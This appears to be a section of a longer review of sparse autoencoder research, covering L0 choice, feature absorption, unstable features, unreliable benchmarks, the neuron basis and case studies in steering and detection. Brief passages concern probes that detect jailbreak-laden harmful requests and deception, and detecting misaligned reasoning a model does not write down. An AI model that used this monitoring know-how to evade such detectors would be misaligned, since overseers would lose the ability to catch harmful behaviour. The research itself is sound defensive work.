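### How a sparse autoencoder works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. Its activations for each token are a list of 2,304 numbers, and each SAE had 73,728 learned features. An SAE processes a token in three steps:

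1. The encoder multiplies the 2,304 numbers by learned weights to give every feature a score.
2. The SAE sets most of the scores to zero. One design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the highest scores. Another, JumpReLU, keeps every score above a threshold.
3. The decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's score and adds the results to rebuild the original 2,304 numbers.

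In symbols,

a = σ(E(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Da + b

where x is the original list, x̂ is the reconstruction and a is the list of scores. E and D are the weights of the encoder and decoder, σ is the step that sets scores to zero, and b and c are learned constants. For the token "Canada", the active features might stand for "country", "North America" and "starts with C", to use an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*.

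Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The designer can raise λ to get fewer active features, or use TopK to set the number directly. L0 is the average number of features active on each token. The loss has the same form as RiskSLIM's. Neither term measures whether a feature matches something the language model uses.

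With an L0 of 160, only about 0.2% of the 73,728 features are active on each token. The SAE is sparse on any one token, as a single decision can be sparse, but its full set of features is longer than the list of numbers it replaces. Even 160 features per token are too many for a person to read, so analysts often pick out the few that seem most important.

### How a low L0 distorts the features

A penalty on active features can make an SAE leave out a feature that ought to be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) describe this problem, known as feature absorption, in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. A passage about algebra is also about mathematics, so a "mathematics" feature and an "algebra" feature should both be active. But if the direction for "algebra" already includes the direction for "mathematics", the SAE can rebuild the activations equally well with "algebra" alone.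 Training favours leaving out "mathematics" because doing so lowers L0 by one.

An analyst who saw that the "mathematics" feature activates on passages about arithmetic and geometry would reasonably label it "mathematics". But that label would wrongly predict that the feature also activates on algebra. Switching the feature off to test how the model performs without mathematics would also be misleading, because the "algebra" feature would still provide mathematical information.

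Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied a more general problem. Suppose half of all passages are about French cooking, a quarter are about France but not cooking, and a quarter are about cooking but not France. The model represents "France" and "cooking" as perpendicular directions of length one. An SAE has two features but can use only one at a time. It could learn the two correct directions, or it could learn "France" and a mixed direction halfway between the two:

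| Passage | Share of passages | Squared error with correct features | Squared error with the mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| French cooking | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| France only | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Cooking only | 25% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The mixed feature gives a quarter of the error, so training will select it. It will also fire on recipes that have nothing to do with France, and anyone who strengthens it to make the model write about cooking will also get some text about France. If the SAE could use two features at once, the correct pair would have no error.

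Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in artificial data, where they knew the correct features because they had created them. In their first test, two of five features were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. They then started another SAE at the correct features but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from them.

A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an average squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right features had 4.88. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting this error against L0, which here would have led them to choose the trained SAE over the correct one.

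Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but less severely. At an L0 of 18, many features were still correct, whereas at 5 every feature was affected. An SAE that started with L0 too high and was then lowered to 11 learned the right features, while one that started too low never fully recovered. A designer who is unsure should therefore allow too many active features rather than too few, contrary to the usual preference for sparsity.

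In real language models, nobody knows the correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested how well a few features could detect a known concept, such as the language of a text. Performance peaked at an L0 of about 200. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose choosing L0 by measuring how much the decoder's directions overlap. Mixed features share components, so overlap should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the artificial data. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, however, overlap stayed low over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is far too low than at finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to be active too often and others not often enough.

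### Recovering features that researchers planted

An SAE can fail even when L0 is correct. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of features and L0. They counted a known direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

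When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200 features.

In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which is a serious limitation for an analyst looking for something rare. However, some of the planted features were active only about three times in a million, so they would have been hard for any method to learn.

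Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs did much better on their artificial data, probably because their 50 features were all exactly perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions, where two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.1. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions it would be about 0.02, so crowding may be a smaller problem in real models. But the planted features were active independently of one another, while concepts in real text are often correlated, and SAEs tend to mix correlated concepts.

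For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions that were partly random. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values, kept those directions close to their random starting values, or fixed the encoder at random. If the usual tests detect real features, full training should win easily. These are the results for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160:

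| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Targeted edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The test of targeted edits comes closest to measuring counterfactual fidelity. Researchers replace some of the feature scores for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit works if the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

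Korznikov and colleagues also tested interpretability. A language model described each feature based on passages that activated it, and a second model used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 87% of the time for the best partly random SAE.

These small gaps show that a high score is weak evidence of real features. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any concept by chance, which is presumably how random directions scored 0.69 on detecting concepts. But the claim that random baselines match trained SAEs is overstated, because no single baseline did well on every test. Fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and 20 of 30 on edits.

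The version with the best scores for edits and interpretability was also only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that value, so training can change it a good deal. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, was trained without restrictions. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

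A defender of SAEs could argue that several features together may represent a concept even if no single feature does. To test this, Korznikov and colleagues let a simple classifier use five features instead of one, and the best baselines scored only 3% to 8% lower than the trained SAEs. They still describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

Statistical filters can reduce the number of chance matches. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, gave each feature an artificial copy that had the same correlations with the other features but no connection to the task. A feature passed only if it was clearly more useful than its copy. When the task was judging whether film reviews were positive, 129 of 512 very active features passed, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. Failing the filter shows only that a feature did not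 visibly help with this task, not that it is noise or a spurious correlation, as Enkhbayar calls the rest. A feature for legal language, for example, has no reason to predict whether someone liked a film.

### Features that change between training runs

If a feature belongs to the language model, it should appear again when someone trains a new SAE on the same data. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and data order. They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the language model's predictions.

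In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features on average had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Four other models gave similar results, but in two Gemma models, about nine in ten of the top features had a match.

Delisle and Tan traced the problem to a few extremely large activations, which make a single direction account for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in these models. An SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. For example, it can produce (2, 0) with one feature, or by adding (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both are exact and have the same TopK loss, so which one the SAE learns depends on how training started. This resembles the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well.

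It also explains why such features look important. Removing (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), which contains an unwanted −1 that the removed feature had cancelled. In four models, errors of this kind accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage from removing top features. The features' apparent importance came mostly from how the SAE had divided up the direction, so an analyst who studied the top-ranked features would learn little about the language model.

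The dominant direction also inflates the variance explained. SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only two-thirds of the variance outside that direction.

Delisle and Tan tested several repairs:

- Adding a penalty on the size of the scores raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 features with a match from 6% to 95%. L0 barely changed, from 64.0 to 63.5.
- Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.
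- For an existing SAE, leaving features aligned with that direction out of the ranking gave between 77.5% and 96%. This meant excluding at most 4% of features.

The first repair shows that L0 is a poor guide to this problem, since two SAEs with practically the same L0 differed enormously in how well their top features recurred. The full set of features remained unstable even after the second repair, when only about half had a match. Delisle and Tan cite another study in which individual features often failed to recur but the spaces they spanned together largely did. This suggests that groups of features may be more trustworthy than single ones, though analysts usually label features one at a time.

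More stable features were not always more useful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five top features. With the third repair, the success rate rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B but only to 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Unreliable benchmarks and missed passages

Researchers need reliable tests to know whether a repair works. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six evaluations from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and concluded that nobody should use two of them. Both measure what happens to a concept when researchers switch off the features linked to it. At some settings, both scores fell during training, so an untrained SAE scored better than a trained one.

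Random variation between runs was also a problem. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE. One score averaged 0.094, but two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 on that score before a single run of each could reliably distinguish them.

Chanin then compared four similar SAEs, as designers do when they adjust a method. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can favour an SAE with the wrong features when L0 is too low. The most reliable of the other tests checks whether a few features can detect a concept, using 113 datasets instead of the usual five. More datasets might also improve the remaining tests.

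Most tests of interpretability start from passages that activate a feature, so they can miss similar passages that should activate it but don't. Tian and colleagues looked for such passages by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and asking it to write ten more like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new passages that activated it.

Most features did well, but of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new passages were suitable, the researchers showed people some that had failed to activate the feature. People judged 79% of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it.

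About 6% of these clearly labelled features were therefore unreliable. The figure for all features could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded nearly 80% of their original sample, mainly features that were too rare or did not respond to shortened passages. They also found that average sensitivity was lower in SAEs with more features. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may respond only to some kinds of harmful request, and someone reading the passages that activate it cannot tell which kinds it misses.

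### Models with fewer weights

Researchers can make the model itself sparse by setting most of its weights to zero, instead of adding an SAE to a finished model. Sparsity in this sense refers to the number of connections between the model's parts.

OpenAI researchers trained small language models in this way in 2025 and looked for circuits, which are sets of parts that can do a task without the rest of the model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the smallest circuits they found for simple tasks had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

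Zhang tested whether pruning, which removes weights from a model after training, has the same benefit for image classifiers. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang looked for the smallest circuit that reproduced the model's decisions about that class to a set standard. Zhang replaced the activation of every part outside the circuit with that part's average.

| | Original model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
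|---|---|---|---|
| How clearly the weights divide into groups | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Connections in a circuit | | about 3 times fewer | about 9 times fewer |
| Parts in a circuit | 15.0% of all parts | slightly more | slightly more |

Pruning left the circuits with far fewer connections, but it removed connections throughout the model, and the circuits still contained at least as large a share of those that remained. The circuits also had slightly more parts, which a reader would have to interpret. Fifteen percent of this model is about 11,000 parts, far too many for anyone to follow.

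Zhang found that restoring removed weights inside a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped much less. A circuit can therefore have good counterfactual fidelity and still be unreadable.

The two results are compatible, because OpenAI's models were sparse throughout training and Zhang's became sparse afterwards. The studies also counted different things. Some of OpenAI's 16-fold reduction may just reflect the smaller number of connections in the whole model, so it would help to know how many parts those circuits contained.

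Sparse attention, an earlier attempt to make a model's internal workings sparse, also had disappointing results. Attention is how a model combines information from different words, and some researchers expected sparse attention to show which few words mattered. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, found no such benefit on three text classification tasks. Before the models applied attention, the internal representation of each word already contained information from many others. As attention became sparser, it matched the measured influence of the words less closely.

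### The return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether anyone needs SAEs to make a model readable. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape found in both.

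Hardly any neurons in the last layer of that image model were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that later design improvements raised the share to at least 99% without changing the model's size or training data. This suggests that the problem was partly that model's design. Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function.

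*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical study from Goodfire, describes neurons as both sparse and readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) explains that the researchers kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer for every token, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already traced how a model produces its output and found that neurons were as sparse as SAE features.

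The Goodfire sparsity figure comes from one model, so inneratom-ai tested 23 others with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The larger models are therefore sparser only as a proportion, and someone who has to read the neurons will care about the number.

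In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that earlier work paid too much attention to what activates a neuron and too little to what it contributes. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the word "John" more likely both in text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in unrelated text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

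A neuron may still do different jobs at different times. Even a readable neuron can be hard to use to change a model's behaviour precisely. For example, switching off the "John" neuron would probably affect answers about both the Gospel and the password tool. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

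Other researchers are sceptical of Cammarata's broader conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

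Anthropic, which helped to popularise SAEs, has changed its interpretability team's priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking models down completely into understandable parts, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting misaligned reasoning that the model does not write down.

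## Cases in which analysts relied on sparse features

Researchers have used SAE features to detect harmful requests, change what a model writes about, remove a bias from a classifier and explain how language models reason. In some cases, they also compared the features with a simpler method or tried hard to prove the features' labels wrong. Those cases are better evidence of usefulness than reconstruction or readability scores.

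### Features labelled "reasoning"

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question. Several groups looked for the features behind this ability by comparing how strongly each feature activates on such reasoning and on ordinary text, and they called the features with the largest differences "reasoning features". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that the two kinds of text also use different words. Written reasoning is full of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that only detects "wait" would also show a large difference.

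Ma and colleagues first repeated the usual method. They took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 of ordinary text, each up to 64 tokens long, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They then averaged these values for each kind of text and measured the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, a statistic called Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. They did this for 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, keeping the 100 features with the largest gaps each time. The top 100 had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04, so these features separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

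The top features depended heavily on the choice of dataset. For six layers of the Gemma 3 models, the researchers compared the top 100 features from mathematics problems with the top 100 from general questions. Only 11 to 32 features were on both lists. If these features represented reasoning in general, most of them should have appeared on both.

### Why a sparse code keeps "wait"

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this problem. They describe the activations for a passage of reasoning as

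h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, such as its phrasing and its particular steps. The varied part is random and spread evenly over k − 1 other directions. The SAE already has a feature for every direction and chooses the scores z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the scores)

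where W contains the directions. Because the directions are perpendicular, the SAE can choose each score separately. The best choice moves each true value towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that.

Suppose the cue and the varied part both have length one, and λ/2 is 0.25. The cue's score is 0.75, so 56% of its squared length remains. The fate of the varied part depends on how many directions share it:

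| Directions sharing the varied part | Typical size in each direction | Squared length kept, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 42% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2% |

With 100 directions, nearly every value is below 0.25 and disappears, although together they were as large as the cue. The theorem states that the average squared length kept is at most

b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

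so it shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK. If 1,000 directions share the varied part and the SAE can use ten features, it keeps at most about 17%.

The sparsity penalty is smaller for recording one strong signal than for recording many weak ones. The sparse model in the earlier medical example kept the blood marker and dropped the treatment for a related reason.

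The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction. If a language model used a single direction for "working through a problem", the SAE would keep that direction as readily as it keeps the one for "wait". Real reasoning also has recurring steps, such as checking a sum, and an SAE might learn a feature for each one. Ma and colleagues accept that their model is simplified and use the model to motivate experiments.

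### Attempts to prove the labels wrong

In the first experiment, the researchers found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They usually added three tokens to a 64-token passage. A feature that represents reasoning should hardly respond, because adding "wait" to a news story does not turn it into reasoning. But in the 14 main combinations, between 45% and 90% of the top 100 features responded. In eight more combinations, which used other models or other ways of ranking the features, the range was 43% to 96%.

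Those figures include small responses, and counting only large effects lowers the range for the main combinations to 23–66%. For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the inserted words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that real reasoning produced. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. A few very active features probably dominate the average, so inserted words may explain much less of what a typical feature responds to.

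The second experiment examined features that had not responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, read passages that activated a feature and guessed what pattern the feature detected. It then wrote ordinary text containing that pattern and paraphrased the reasoning without it. The researchers ran both kinds of text through the original model. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five texts of each kind per round, and could stop after finding three counterexamples of each kind.

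None of the 248 features from the main combinations passed, nor did any of the 126 from the other eight. One feature activated on sentences in which a writer planned how to answer a question "effectively". It also activated on a passage with similar adverbs about stocking an office break room with coffee, but not on a plain solution to a sum about stickers. An analyst who had seen only the original passages could easily have labelled the feature "planning an answer".

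Ma and colleagues use a deliberately strict definition of a reasoning feature. The feature must activate much more on reasoning than on other text, must not activate just because of words that often accompany reasoning, and must stay active when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different style. Even a good detector could fail this test if an opponent had enough attempts to find paraphrases it misses. For example, a feature that misses one paraphrase in ten at random would miss at least three out of 50 about 89% of the time.

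But most features failed much sooner than that. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and 75% of them needed no more than two rounds, or ten paraphrases. A feature that missed one in ten paraphrases would miss three within the first ten only about 7% of the time. Most of these features therefore missed Gemini's paraphrases often, though they would probably do better on ordinary reasoning, which hasn't been rewritten to avoid the words they respond to.

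A more serious weakness is that Gemini judged what counted as reasoning, although the researchers measured the activations themselves. One of its "non-reasoning" passages is a plan for packing fragile china, which some people would call reasoning. In another case, the original writer was working out how to answer a question about recent AI research, but Gemini's paraphrase only reported the trends. If a paraphrase removes the reasoning, the feature should not activate. Having people check a sample of these passages would help.

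The experiments also tested features one at a time. Ma and colleagues say that a language model may spread reasoning over many features, or that one feature may respond to both a cue and some real aspect of reasoning. The results therefore give a strong reason not to label a feature "reasoning" just because it activates more on reasoning, but they do not show that SAEs miss reasoning altogether.

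Some earlier researchers had also strengthened these features and found that the model reasoned for longer. Ma and colleagues explain how this could happen even if the features were mislabeled. Strengthening a "wait" feature makes the model write "wait" more often, and a model that has just written "wait" tends to reconsider. The feature would then be useful for controlling the model even though its label was wrong.

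Ma and colleagues tried strengthening three features, but none of the changes improved accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with the first, second and third features respectively. On competition mathematics, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% with the first two and did not change with the third. The paper describes these changes as minimal or as degradations, but "minimal" fits only the third feature. The researchers tried only one strength, which may have been high enough to disrupt the model, so the test reveals little about the effect of a smaller increase.

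### Detecting harmful requests

Companies that run language models want to detect harmful requests. They can compare SAE features with other detection methods by testing each on labelled examples. The usual alternative is a linear probe, a linear model applied directly to the language model's activations. A probe uses all the activations, so nobody can read it as a short list of concepts.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two on Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests, some with added jailbreaks, wording designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The harmless requests included tasks on harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. They tested the detectors on other datasets with new jailbreaks.

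The researchers expected sparse detectors to do better on the unfamiliar requests. A detector with only a few features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The results were the opposite:

- The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests, with an AUC above 0.99.
- The best single SAE feature could not even fit the training data.
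- About 20 features were enough for familiar requests, but performance was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAE on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

To see whether the SAE had lost information, the researchers trained another linear probe on its reconstruction of the activations. Performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test requests but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so a test on familiar requests alone would hardly have revealed the loss.

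Smith and colleagues could not tell why the sparse detectors did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly. The result fits Ma and colleagues' suggestion that a model may spread a complicated concept over many features. For an operator who only needs to block harmful requests, the probe is more useful, even though people can't read it.

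Kantamneni and colleagues tested many more datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), including conditions that they thought might favour SAEs. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE detectors rarely beat ordinary ones, except when many of the training labels were wrong and perhaps when there were few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding SAEs to an analyst's other tools would help, but they could not find a way of combining SAE detectors with ordinary ones that consistently beat a combination of ordinary ones alone. Testing the combination is fairer than comparing the detectors directly, because a method can do worse on average and still help in some cases.

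Newer SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active features, but the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Other comparisons from the time were mixed. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE detectors. They also cite a study of biology-related misuse in which SAEs had a slight advantage when researchers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method did not consistently beat ordinary probes that can also use the whole prompt.

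Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, objects that most evaluations use clean labels and data that hardly changes, so they may underestimate the value of SAEs in practice. The concern is reasonable, but Smith and colleagues deliberately changed the data, and the sparse detectors did worse.

### Steering what a model writes

Steering means changing a model's internal activations to change its output. To make a model write about baseball, for example, a researcher can find a "baseball" feature and hold it at a high value. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) found that simpler methods worked better than this, and that asking for the topic in the prompt was much more effective.

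AxBench gives a model ordinary instructions while a method tries to add a concept to its answers. A language model then scores each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The benchmark combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. A method therefore can't do well by filling every answer with a concept such as baseball and ignoring the instruction.

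In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because the features had poor labels. Language models had written those labels after reading passages that activated each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They matched each feature to the tag that best fitted the posts where it was often active, then kept the best 50 matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, while AxBench had used one strength for all.

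With these changes, steering with SAE features came close to AxBench's results for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that takes little compute and adds a small number of weights, but it still did not match prompting. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared when the researchers scored only how well the answers included the concept, so many of the new labels probably described the features correctly.

The comparison with LoRA is less convincing, because the LoRA results came from the original benchmark's concepts and the SAE results came from concepts Jørgensen and Hansen selected. Prompting also scored better on the new concepts than on the original ones, so the new ones may have been easier. The method also needs labelled examples, so it loses one of the main advantages of an SAE, which is finding features without them.

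Jørgensen and Hansen also compared SAEs that had about ten active features per token to less sparse ones. The number of active features made little difference to steering. This experiment gives designers no strong reason to prefer fewer active features, although earlier work had suggested that readable features were better for steering in sparser SAEs.

Even a feature with a correct label can be hard to use for steering. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's predictions changed. They rarely found one consistent effect. For example, a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word will make "apple" more likely in one passage and "Tuesday" more likely in another, so an analyst could describe accurately what it does and still be unable to use it to make the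 model write a particular word.

Features linked to facts had more regular effects, but these effects usually varied in several ways. An automatic search selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the type of SAE, to change which country the model associated with a city. Those totals cover many cities, and only some of the features would be active for any one city. Still, an explanation can become that long when it has to support a change across many cases.

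Labels based on the text that activates a feature do not reveal this problem. Liu and Deng (2026) explain in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such a label describes where a feature appears but not what would change if someone removed it. An analyst who wants counterfactual fidelity has to remove the feature and see what changes.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) report one of the clearest successes in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession, and no one could detect the mistake from the training labels.

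The researchers estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's answers and kept the 67 with the largest effects. They read passages that activated each one and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including one that responded to words about women in women's biographies, and switched those features off. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

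| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would give answers that matched gender about 50% of the time, so removing the features eliminated most of the bias. After retraining on the original biased data, the classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. The researchers used the balanced data to choose the neurons in the fourth row, while the person judging the features did not have that data, yet removing the neurons worked much less well. When the researchers used the balanced data to choose 55 features automatically,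 overall accuracy was the same as with human judgment, but accuracy in the worst group was lower, at 62.9%.

People could make these judgments because the important features were readable. In a separate test, people rated randomly chosen features 52.8 out of 100 for interpretability and random neurons 32.6. The 30 features with the largest effects on this classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 36.0 for the corresponding neurons. The experiment might have failed if the relevant features had been no clearer than the randomly chosen ones, whose score was not very high. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might find the features harder to read.

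The small number of features did help someone act here, because a person can inspect 67 features in an afternoon but not the hundreds of thousands in the full set of SAEs that the researchers trained for this model. But the researchers chose those 67 by their estimated effect on the model's answer, which the number of active features does not measure. They also tested the result by switching features off, so a wrong judgment about a feature would have shown up as poor accuracy on the balanced data.

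The task suited SAEs well because gender appears in biographies through stable cues, such as "she", "he" and first names, and a sparse code tends to keep such cues. The researchers also knew what might be wrong when they judged the features, because they had set up the bias themselves. An analyst who did not suspect gender could have misjudged some of the less obvious features. Pythia-70M is also tiny by current standards, so the experiment does not show that the same inspection would be practical in a large model.

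Another experiment in the same paper studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. Fewer than 100 parts explained most of the model's performance, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. But some of those parts were error terms, which contain whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct and which nobody could interpret. Removing the error terms from the model's main stream of information severely damaged performance.

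### Looking for something unknown

Smith and colleagues found one good use for SAEs in their work on harmful requests. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training examples seemed to detect question marks. They checked the data and found that the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. A detector could therefore have scored well by looking for a question mark. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, so the SAE probably helped the linear probe that later outperformed it.

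Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a similar problem in a dataset about grammar. One feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's own labels did, because many of the labels were wrong. They could also find such problems without an SAE, for example by reading the texts that scored highest on an ordinary linear probe. SAEs can therefore be useful for checking data, but it is not clear that they are better than linear probes, which take much less compute.

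Researchers can also use SAEs to form hypotheses about a collection of texts, as Movva, Peng and colleagues proposed in *Sparse autoencoders for hypothesis generation* (2025). Suppose a newspaper has 20,000 headlines and knows how many people clicked on each. An SAE can represent each headline as a few active features. An analyst then selects the features that best predict clicks and reads the headlines that activate them. If one of these features activates on headlines that address the reader as "you", the analyst might hypothesize that such headlines get more clicks.

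The newspaper can check this pattern on other headlines, so a bad label wastes little more than the time spent testing it. To find out whether adding "you" attracts readers, it would need to test different headlines on the same story, because editors might use "you" mostly for stories that people would click on anyway.

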